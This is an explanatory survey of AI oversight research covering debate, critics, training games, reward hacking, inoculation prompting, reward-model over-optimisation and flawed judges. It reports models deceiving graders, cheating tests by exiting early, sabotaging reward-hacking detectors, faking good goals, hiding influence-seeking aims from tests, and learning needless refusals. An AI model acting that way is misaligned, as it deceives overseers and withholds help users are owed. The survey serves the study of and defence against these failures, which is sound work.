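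Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the debate short by no longer requiring the honest side to find the flaw. A prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims, and an estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It breaks that subclaim up in turn, and the process repeats until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. The scoring compares each estimate with the estimates one level down, and the last estimate with the person's judgement. The prover gains the size of the estimator's error if it named the right direction and loses that amount otherwise.

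Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can reject the main claim and still give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth. On average, the prover therefore gains nothing by hiding a flaw that it cannot find itself.

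Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low without needing much more computing power. The computing power required grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so each round can have only a few.

Honest provers win only if their arguments are stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears if a quarter of those favourable studies are flawed, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion requires ten subclaims to all be true, one false subclaim can overturn it, so ρ is 10.

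An honest prover earns a larger reward when ρ is lower. The prover's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. At a depth of three, this is 1/256 for the first example and 1/10,000 for the second. As the payoff shrinks, the estimator must be more precise to keep a liar from earning as much as an honest prover, which takes more computing power. The method improves on checking the whole argument only when ρ is well below the number of subclaims in each step.

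The method answers half of the objection. It stops obfuscated arguments from earning reward by rejecting all arguments that are equally fragile, including honest ones, because it cannot distinguish between them. The proof assumes that people judge the simplest claims correctly. If people share a blind spot about some of those claims, the prover can still earn reward by steering the debate to them. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem, which rested on a different definition of stability.

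### Making work easier to check

Developers can also reward an AI for producing work that a weaker system can check. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Anil and colleagues, who in 2021 described a game between a powerful, untrusted prover and a weaker, trusted verifier. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues developed the game into a training method for language models. They trained one prover to support its solutions with reasoning that people or smaller models can check accurately, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that look right.

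In such a game, the helpful prover gets a reward when the verifier accepts its correct solution, and the sneaky prover gets one when the verifier accepts its wrong solution. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The sneaky prover exploits the verifier's blind spots, but each one it finds supplies examples that train the verifier to close it. The helpful prover has to write solutions in a way that the sneaky prover cannot easily copy.

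To reward the sneaky prover for wrong solutions, developers must know which solutions are wrong. They can train on mathematics problems with an answer key, but the third view is meant for work that has none. A verifier may also learn to spot the errors its sneaky prover tends to make but still miss others. Recchia and colleagues suggest testing verifiers on difficult problems from many fields, with the errors already marked by experts.

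### More accurate or only more confident

Early experiments on debate were encouraging. Two 2024 studies, one by Khan and colleagues and one by Kenton and colleagues, compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Recchia and colleagues report in *FindTheFlaws* that judges in both studies were more accurate with debate, and that stronger debaters made them more accurate still. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges answered questions about short stories that only the debaters had read.

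It is easy to do better than trusting an adviser that is wrong half the time, because trusting it is no better than tossing a coin. Real AI systems usually give the answer they find most likely, so trusting them is often a good strategy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that oversight methods should have to do better than simply trusting this kind of adviser. They note that Kenton and colleagues found this hard to achieve reliably, and they knew of no published test in which human judges had achieved it with a leading model as the adviser.

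Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model answered more questions correctly than either people or the model did alone. On factual questions, people did best when they did not talk to the model, and the odds of a correct answer fell by about 7% with each further turn of conversation. Hard questions probably led to longer conversations, which would explain part of this. But Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered the questions they could and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

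That strategy can look like good supervision. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, and so gets 55% right. The model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. If the person accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know the answer themselves, they get 40% + 60% × 70%, or 82%. Together they score higher than either does alone, even though the person hasn't checked any answer they didn't already know.

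For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. They knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then had about 20 minutes to research each question online. Half of them also received research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them test its answer.

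The guidance did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anyone who accepted every answer without reading further would have scored 75%.

After doing their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But many treated the absence of a contradiction as support. One participant found nothing that disputed the AI's answer and concluded that it must be correct.

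The quality of the guidance may explain some of this. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions attached to wrong answers would lead a non-expert towards the truth. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and nobody had rewarded it for helping these participants. The trial shows that a critic can fail to make its supervisors more accurate, but it did not test the incentive the third view depends on.

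Recchia and colleagues had tried something closer to debate in an earlier pilot, in which 192 people answered four questions each. An older model was right 75% of the time on its own. People who could question it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not clearly different from the model's own accuracy.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) looked more closely at the effect of two-sided arguments in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Few of the participants could solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

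| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The third column is the participants' false positive rate. One-sided arguments raised it and two-sided arguments lowered it the most, as supporters of debate would expect. Participants also called the one-sided arguments helpful most often, in 83% of cases, so a critic rated by how helpful it feels might learn to write more one-sided arguments.

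Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The difference column doesn't support this, since people shown the AI's full reasoning did equally well. Each percentage also rests on only about 100 verdicts, so a seven-point gap between two groups, such as 54.2% versus 46.9%, is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

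A reviewer may reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. For example, it might reject a proof because of an imaginary error on line 3 and miss the real one on line 9. In most experiments on debate and critique, this would count as a success. *FindTheFlaws* therefore supplies solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban in which experts have marked or described the errors, so researchers can score a reviewer's verdict separately from whether it found the error. One part of the collection contains only arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify what is wrong with it, so a reviewer that looks only at verdicts would accept all of them.

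Such annotations would also help explain why a method fails. If debate becomes less accurate on harder questions, judges may be finding the arguments harder to follow, or debaters may be winning more often with false claims. In the second case, further training would make the debaters less honest. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from verdicts alone, so they need a record of which claimed flaws were real.

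### What trial would settle it

In these experiments, AI help led reviewers to find more of the faults that experts or contractors had planted, but it sometimes made reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. None of the human trials followed a critic or debater as training increasingly rewarded it for winning the reviewers' approval. The third view is most at risk under such training, because rewarding approval can make a model more convincing without making it more correct.

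A decisive trial would use work whose faults experts have located in advance, including kinds that reviewers usually miss. Some reviewers would work alone, some would see only the AI's own verdict, some would have help from a critic trained on reviewers' ratings, and some would judge a debate between models trained to win. Researchers would record how many wrong outputs each group accepted, how many right ones it rejected, whether its members could locate the fault, and how confident they were when mistaken. The trial would need almost 400 verdicts on wrong outputs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong outputs accepted, and more if each person gave several verdicts.

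The researchers would repeat these measurements as the critic's training continued. If reviewers' ratings of the critic kept rising after the number of real faults they found had levelled off, the critic would have started to exploit the reviewers. The researchers would also train new models on each group's verdicts and test those models against the experts' answers. McAleese and colleagues considered a similar comparison ideal for their own critics, but too expensive to run.

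## The fourth view: shape what the model aims at

A critic that can predict which faults its reviewers will believe can use this ability to report real faults or to invent them. On the fourth view, developers should expect any capable model to gain this ability, whatever they do. Training on human writing already teaches a model a lot about people, and each reward gives it more information about the grader (whatever assigns the score). Developers should therefore work on the model's aims, which determine whether it corrects its supervisors' mistakes or exploits them.

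An aim in this sense need not involve feeling. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" mostly for internal features that steer a model's behaviour across many situations, and does not claim that models have desires the way people do.

### The training game

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra argued that ordinary training on human feedback would push a capable model towards pleasing the grader. In her scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, rewards it for results that people like, and takes only basic and obvious safety measures. Alex comes to understand that people are training it, and roughly how. It can then earn the most reward by "playing the training game", which means behaving well except where misleading its supervisors would score higher.

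Suppose, with invented numbers, that supervisors judge correctly on 95% of tasks, always approving honest answers. On the other 5%, they approve an honest answer 30% of the time and a convincing false one 90% of the time. A model that is always honest gets approval 96.5% of the time, and a model that plays the training game gets it 99.5% of the time. If better supervision cuts the 5% to 2.5%, the gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.5, but honesty still scores lower.

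Cotra expects most simple remedies to change Alex's best strategy but not its motive. She goes through several in *Appendices*, on the blog Cold Takes. Well-informed people could grade how Alex treats badly informed ones, for instance by rewarding it for telling the truth to people who believe the Earth is flat. But Alex could act as though the best graders Magma can find were always watching, and those graders have blind spots too. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, she writes, using the brightest scholars of the age as graders would not have made complete honesty the best strategy. Magma could also require Alex to justify its actions. This would work well in mathematics, where proofs are easy to check, but less well in policy or economics, where flawed arguments convince many clever people.

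She thinks varied training is more likely to help. Researchers trained an agent to collect a gem in a maze where the gem was always yellow, and it learned to seek yellow things. It would probably have learned to seek gems if their colours had varied. If Alex cannot tell whether a conservative or a liberal will grade its answer, it may manipulate less, but some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone. Varied tasks may also teach Alex to work out how to get reward in each new situation, because fixed habits such as "do something basically reasonable" would fail too often.

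The argument depends on training finding the strategy that scores best. Cotra would become more optimistic if researchers could repeatedly show that a model has some ability, reward it for using that ability, and correctly predict that it will do something else instead. She gave little weight to the experiments of 2022 because the models of the time lacked the awareness to play the training game. Models have since become more aware. OpenAI, for example, observed elaborate metagaming in one model by the end of its capabilities training. But reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, does not appear in every model tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) took a test that had found reward-seeking in an OpenAI model, repeated it on the open model Olmo 3, and did not find reward-seeking there.

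### Reward-seekers and other fitness-seekers

A model playing the training game might pursue aims other than reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a wider family of aims that includes reward-seeking. An aim is "fit" if models with it tend to survive training and testing and end up in use. A model might seek reward for the whole task, or only the reward that follows its current action. It might also seek to be deployed, even if that means giving up reward. These aims are all simple and apply in every situation, and a capable model with any of them would do well in training.

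A schemer also does well in training, but only as a means to some long-term goal of its own. Redwood Research thinks this may make schemers less likely, because the extra reasoning from the long-term goal to good scores doesn't help in training and could gradually disappear.

Developers can notice some of these aims more easily than others. In what Redwood Research calls an honest test, developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training in an isolated container. A model that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to deploy it. A model that seeks influence over how the deployed AI behaves will decline the offer, so the test won't reveal its aim. The test also fails if the model doesn't believe the developers.

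Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer could produce 100 models, of which 40 have good aims, 40 seek reward and 20 seek influence. An honest test catches 90% of the reward-seekers and none of the others. Among the 64 models that pass, the share with good aims rises from 40% to 63%, so the test is useful. But 20 of the 24 bad models that remain seek influence and hide it. A developer who repeats the test will find very little and may wrongly conclude that the problem is nearly solved.

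Training a model against the test is riskier than throwing away models that fail it, because the model may learn only to distrust the test. Redwood Research expects competition to make such training tempting. Developers who keep detecting bad aims can deploy the model anyway, train against the warning signs or fall behind their rivals.

Real models are unlikely to have such clear-cut aims. In one of Redwood Research's messier cases, a model thinks of itself as a helpful assistant that follows instructions, but training has taught it that users want whatever gets rewarded. Like the coffee robot that ignored orders for a medium cup, this model is wrong about what people want. It might behave better if someone convinced it that the user did not want the rewarded result.

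### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Cotra's worry about varied tasks now has a mathematical counterpart. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

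The basic idea resembles natural selection. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in half of its attempts at a task. Those attempts earn 0.8 on average and the others earn 0.6. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the share that involves thinking about the grader rises from 50% to 57%. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives the same answer:

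change in a trait's average level = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Here, that is 0.05 / 0.7, or about 7 points. The full equation also has a term for changes in the trait that don't come from selection. The formula only requires the trait to correlate with reward, so a trait can spread without causing the success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on features inside a language model during 20 steps of training on school mathematics. The sign of a feature's initial correlation with reward predicted the direction of its change, but not the size. This supports the equation, but a feature that matters for arithmetic is much simpler than an aim.

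Variety matters because a habit learned in one environment may be useless in the next. Suppose a model has 1,000 practice attempts in total. A habit specific to one environment succeeds with probability n/(n + 10) after n attempts there. Predicting what the grader rewards is harder to learn, but practice in any environment improves it in all of them, so it succeeds with probability N/(N + 250) after N total attempts.

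| Number of environments | Attempts in each | Success of specific habits | Success of asking what the grader rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 91% | 80% |
| 100 | 10 | 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9% | 80% |

With the same grader and the same amount of practice, training favours the specific habits when there are ten environments and thinking about the grader when there are a hundred.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result by simulation. In its toy model, reward-seeking becomes more common as training becomes more varied, if it gives an average advantage in skill and carries over to new environments at least as well as specific skills do. With enough variety, reward-seeking can then become dominant even if the model hardly ever does it at first. The toy model assumes that getting better at a task does not also make a model better at seeking reward, which *Physics of RL* calls "probably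 pretty unrealistic".

An honest strategy can carry over too. "Work out what the user wants and do it" applies in a thousand environments just as well as "work out what the grader rewards". Varied training environments therefore discourage narrow habits, but they do not by themselves favour reward-seeking over honesty. Which of the two the model learns depends on the tasks where the grader rewards something the user does not want, and on which strategy the model tries first.

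### Teaching values and the reasons for them

Developers have some control over what a model tries first. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model starts with can determine what it ends up learning. On the fourth view, this is a reason to give a model good values before the heaviest reinforcement learning begins, while reward can still strengthen them.

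Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas an earlier version listed separate principles, but it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Under it, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone. Claude may change people's beliefs with evidence and sound argument but not with techniques that exploit their psychological weaknesses or biases, and it should behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. These rules amount to a ban on exploitation, and they assume that Claude will know about the weaknesses.

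OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. The Spec's foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that intent. Honesty and transparency together form a separate value, and human agency is another. Editions from 2025 already forbade the model to manipulate users or conceal relevant facts to steer them towards its own agenda. OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

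Training on values can have broad effects. OpenAI trained a model on a small number of realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and the ability to explain its own thinking. The conversations covered subjects such as health, law and science, and put the model under pressure or gave it competing incentives. On more than 50 tests of good behaviour, the model did better than a comparison model on over 80%. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on an open OpenAI model with their own training data. The trained model was also better at resisting prompts that urged it to take on a harmful persona. Samyani and Jozdien got much weaker results on other models, perhaps because their data was not good enough for those models or because newer models had less room to improve.

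### Inoculation prompting

Values taught early may not survive training that rewards cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack, which means to score well by a route the designers did not intend. They first trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat at programming tasks. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because a model could cheat at them. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that the testing software counts as success.

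When the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on every test of other misconduct, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. It tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking 12% of the time when it was asked to work on that code. It reasoned about pretending to have good goals in about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals. Ordinary RLHF then taught it to behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

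The researchers prevented most of this by changing one line of the model's training instructions to say that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its wider misconduct was 75–90% lower. The researchers' explanation is that the model had associated cheating with being a bad actor, so rewarding cheating also strengthened its tendency to act badly in other ways. Once the model had permission, in their view, cheating became a way of following instructions, as bluffing is part of poker.

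The experiment is good evidence for the fourth view's main premise. Both versions of the model learned to fool the grader and did so constantly in training. But they interpreted fooling the grader differently, and this changed how they behaved in other situations.

However, inoculation does not remove the problem. In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Redwood Research lists several cases in which models still cheated after training, including Claude Opus 4.6, which it thinks Anthropic probably trained with this method. A model may also learn to ignore the permission to cheat. If every training prompt gives that permission, the model can earn the same reward by cheating without reading it.

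Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests that inoculation might strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to other features of the training environment, instead of strengthening the habit of following instructions as intended. Researchers cannot yet predict which will happen.

Another approach is to remove what the model learns from cheating. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) use an automated monitor to detect cheating during training. Penalising the detected cases can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so they instead direct what the model learns from those cases into a separate set of parameters, which they delete afterwards. This also prevented some cheating that the monitor could not detect, but so far they have tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

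### A spillway for reward hacking

Redwood Research proposes giving a model a relatively harmless motive for reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins. The model would want to score well on the current task by whatever criteria the developers describe. When flawed rewards later lead the model to cheat, training should then strengthen this motive instead of a more dangerous one, such as a wish for power.

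After training, developers could easily satisfy this wish by telling the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model values its score ten times as much as the user's benefit, and that it cannot fix a program. Cheating would give it a score of 1 and the user a benefit of 0, while admitting failure would give it a score of 0 and the user a benefit of 0.5.

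| | Value to the model of cheating | Value to the model of admitting failure |
|---|---|---|
| In training | 10 | 0.5 |
| In use, with a full score guaranteed | 10 | 10.5 |

Once the score is guaranteed, even a weak preference for helping the user determines what the model does. But a model without that preference would have no reason to choose either action over the other, so the proposal works only if some good motives survive training.

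The model also has to believe the developers' promise, and its motives have to remain stable while it is in use. The promise would not stop a model that cheats by reflex, without thinking about its score, and a model that has learned to work hard only for a score might stop trying once it has one. Redwood Research also acknowledges that presenting score-seeking as acceptable could make cheating more common and weaken a model's other reasons not to cheat. It recommends the method as a second layer of defence alongside inoculation, for developers who are not confident they can produce a model with good aims. It was still running its first experiments when it published the proposal.

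### When good character is what the grader likes

The main objection to the fourth view is that developers have to judge a model's character by its behaviour. Suppose they reward a model for honest and thoughtful answers to difficult moral questions. A model with good values will give such answers, but so will a model that has learned what its graders admire. These two models correspond to the direct translator and the human simulator in the vault example. A constitution may even help the second model, because it describes in detail what the graders look for.

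Redwood Research makes this objection to its own proposal. If score-seeking becomes a model's dominant motive, the model will behave well in any later training on values in order to score well, so the training may not change what the model aims at.

One reply from people who favour shaping a model's aims is that not all training uses scores. Developers can train a model to imitate examples of good conduct, which may strengthen good motives without rewarding the pursuit of a score. Redwood Research adds that it knows too little about how the leading companies train their models to be confident that this approach would work.

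They also expect traits to be linked. When MacDiarmid and colleagues rewarded one kind of cheating, a range of other bad behaviours appeared too. If developers can link good motives as firmly before reinforcement learning begins, rewarding one may strengthen the rest. The broad improvements that OpenAI found fit this hope but do not confirm it, because a model with a better idea of what graders like would also do well on many tests of good behaviour.

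Another reply is that partial success is still worth having. Redwood Research expects some models to seek reward less when they believe that nobody is training or testing them. If such a model also has some good motives, these would have more influence on the work that people cannot check. This would not help with a model that always acts as though it might be in training. Training may favour such models, because they never lose reward by wrongly assuming that nobody is grading them.

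Anthropic's constitution allows for the possibility that training has failed. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally put not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of its other ethical principles, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. This protects people if Claude's values are slightly wrong but it has sincerely accepted the priority on oversight. But a model that had only learned to please its graders would respect oversight only while doing so was rewarded.

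Redwood Research also recommends keeping some of the best checks out of training, as in the independent audit, but warns that this is not enough. A change in training may teach a model to avoid notice in general, which would improve its results even on checks it had never seen. Developers would need to find out why the change made the model look better before they relied on the improvement.

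## Does training against a flawed judge teach its flaws?

Developers cannot pay people to score millions of outputs, so much of the training described so far relies on automated graders, all of which make mistakes. A roughly accurate grader may be good enough if its mistakes affect only the examples it misgrades. But if a model learns general habits from those mistakes, developers need to find and fix the mistakes before training does more damage.

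### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard account of the damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed true scores to compare with flawed ones, so they let a large reward model stand in for the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised a language model against one of the small ones, and used the large one to measure the result. With reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward followed

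gain in true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the distance between the trained model and the starting model, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number α reflects how much the flawed scores help at first, and β reflects how quickly their errors reduce that benefit. As d grows, the gain peaks and then falls, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak.

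The researchers found a similar curve for a simpler method, in which the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This method makes it easier to see why true reward rises and then falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a model's answers are ordinary, 19.9% are good and 0.1% contain a trick that fools the reward model. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

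| Answers to pick from | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | −0.26 |

With ten answers to pick from, the reward model mostly picks good answers over ordinary ones. With a thousand, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the trick, and if one does, the reward model picks it. The reward model is equally flawed in every row, but a harder search is more likely to find the flaw. In an extreme case, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used optimisation to find gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored above GPT-5's answers, although the model gave random gibberish low scores.

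The curve shows the average damage, but not whether the model has learned a trick for one question or a habit it will apply to questions it has never seen.

### Which mistakes carry over to new questions

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested this in 814 training runs. Their students, two language models from the Qwen and Llama families with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". An answer scored 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. Answering therefore had the higher expected score only if the chance of acceptance was above 50%. In each run, the researchers trained a student on 750 questions and then tested it on about 750 others.

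Students memorised some wrong answers that lenient judges accepted. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, so 9% of the effect carried over. The researchers also built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of all wrong answers. After training, it accepted about 84% of its students' wrong answers to training questions but only about 35% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

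The graders' knowledge also mostly failed to carry over. Some students trained with the answer key, and others with a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. On new questions, these students gained only about one more correct answer per hundred than students whose grader had no information about the answers.

Other errors carried over much further. The table compares the effect of each error on new questions with its effect on training questions.

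| What the grader did | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepted arbitrary wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges rejected | 9% |
| Rejected right answers because it was strict | 17–27% |
| Accepted wrong answers that all the judges accepted | 26% |
| Accepted wrong answers if they were long | 67% |
| Rejected most right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

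A student model can detect the kind of question and the length of its own answer, so it can apply what it learned about either to a new question. It can't predict which new wrong answers an arbitrary rule would accept. Errors that all the judges shared carried over to new questions more than errors specific to one judge, and the form of the answer and the kind of question explained half to two thirds of the shared errors.

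A judge's preference for a particular form of answer can also help. Training against one judge led Llama to answer a set of questions in full sentences, with answers about twice as long as before, and it correctly answered a third of the questions it had previously got wrong.

### Twelve verdicts

The clearest blind spot was the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the 270 capitals that the researchers later tested. At its ordinary setting, a judge based on Qwen accepted so many wrong answers that its students never learned to say "I don't know", so the researchers made it stricter. At the strictest setting, it accepted an answer only if it judged the answer more than about 98% likely to be right. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% chance.

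Llama correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before, though it still named nearly all the present-day ones. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused, so training had not erased most of these answers.

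To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied the judge's verdicts at a more lenient setting, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of test questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected them all (averages of three runs). In both cases Llama refused only 6–8% of ordinary test questions, so a developer who watched the overall refusal rate would have missed the change.

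These are mostly wrongful rejections, and the student does not deceive anyone to benefit from them. It takes a certain 0.5 points over a chance of 1 because its grader has punished correct answers of that kind. This makes the model less helpful to the user, but the grader has not approved any bad work.

The reward scheme may explain why a student often goes further than its judge. Suppose a student is right 95% of the time on one kind of question. If the judge accepts 60% of its right answers, answering earns 0.57 on average, so the student should always answer. If the judge accepts 40%, answering earns 0.38, so the student should always refuse. For example, one judge rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama got right, and its student refused 89% of them. For present-day capitals, the judge rejected 46% and its student refused only 5%. But the arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation.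 In a version with stricter verdicts on the other questions, rejecting only four of the twelve answers raised Llama's refusal rate in the category to 85%, from 31% with none rejected.

A majority vote of five judges from different developers did not help. The judges tended to reject the same right answers, so at the strictest setting the vote still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve. After training with this vote, Qwen refused to name 85% of the capitals it had known, and Llama refused to name 95%. A more lenient vote would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but the researchers did not train with one.

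Even an answer key can have this effect. On one set of questions, grading against the key marked more than a third of right answers wrong because they were worded differently. These errors occurred across all kinds of questions, and the students learned to refuse in general. Llama refused 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs produced a student that answered "I don't know" to everything.

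The students in these experiments stayed close to their starting point because training penalised them for moving away. In a few runs without the penalty, the damage was much greater. Llama's accuracy on new questions fell from 75% to 39% under a lenient judge. In one run, a smaller student answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence because its judge accepted it.

### Answers that work everywhere

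That sentence has a form that a student can use for any question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a similar failure when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge was a language model that compared each response with a reference answer, which should have made its task easy. But the student learned to write only a stock phrase used to introduce a solution, and the judge kept accepting it.

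The researchers then tested a range of judges with generic openings and single punctuation marks, none of which answered anything. Some open models accepted such responses more than 70% of the time. On one test set, GPT-4o accepted one such response up to 35% of the time. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 usually accepted far fewer, but still accepted some. Newer judges may well do better. The failure matters because a student can give such a response without knowing anything about the question, so once training rewards it, the student can use it on any other question too.

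### When bluffing pays

A bluff can also work on every question of a kind. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a model that says whether a program is correct. If it calls the program buggy, it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker confirms this. Nothing checks the verdict "correct". On a buggy program, that verdict is therefore a bluff that always earns a payment b, while an honest attempt earns r only if the counterexample works, which happens with probability p. As a first approximation, honesty survives training if

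p × r / b > 1

Suppose a model finds a working counterexample 70% of the time. If both verdicts earn 1 point, the ratio is 0.7 and bluffing earns more. If the unchecked verdict earns half a point, the ratio is 1.4 and honesty earns more.

The researchers tested the rule on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where saying "I don't know" takes the place of the bluff. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost everywhere. Runs with ratios well below 1 collapsed, and the models bluffed on new cases as well as training cases. In the collapsed models from one set of logic puzzles, a simple classifier that had been fitted to the model's activations before training could still largely separate the true cases from the false ones, so training had changed the models' answers without erasing the underlying information, as with Llama and the capitals.

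When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model got better at honest work before it stopped trying. The researchers compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the starting model's success rate. Both gave the same average reward at first, but only the checker's reward rose as the attempts improved. At a ratio of 0.95 on the logic puzzles, all four runs with the lottery collapsed. The four runs with the checker became less honest and then recovered, ending at 68–85% honest verdicts. Their success rate had risen from 77% to about 86%, which took the ratio above 1.

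Correct programs complicate the rule. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and learning to say it there also makes the model say it about buggy programs. The fuller condition is

p × r / b > 1 + κ

where κ is the strength of this pull, and p now gives more weight to programs on which the model still wavers between the two verdicts. The pull weakens as the model settles on the right answer for correct programs, so runs slightly above a ratio of 1 may become less honest before they improve. Developers cannot avoid the problem by paying a great deal for counterexamples, because the pull also works in the other direction. At a ratio of 3, two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training.

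### Tests that let wrong programs through

A model trained with a flawed grader does not always learn to exploit the flaw. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) fixed the main hypotheses and analyses in advance, then trained small code models on 250 programming problems. Each problem came with about three tests, which some wrong programs passed. One group of models was trained on these tests, and a second group on about a hundred extra tests per problem instead.

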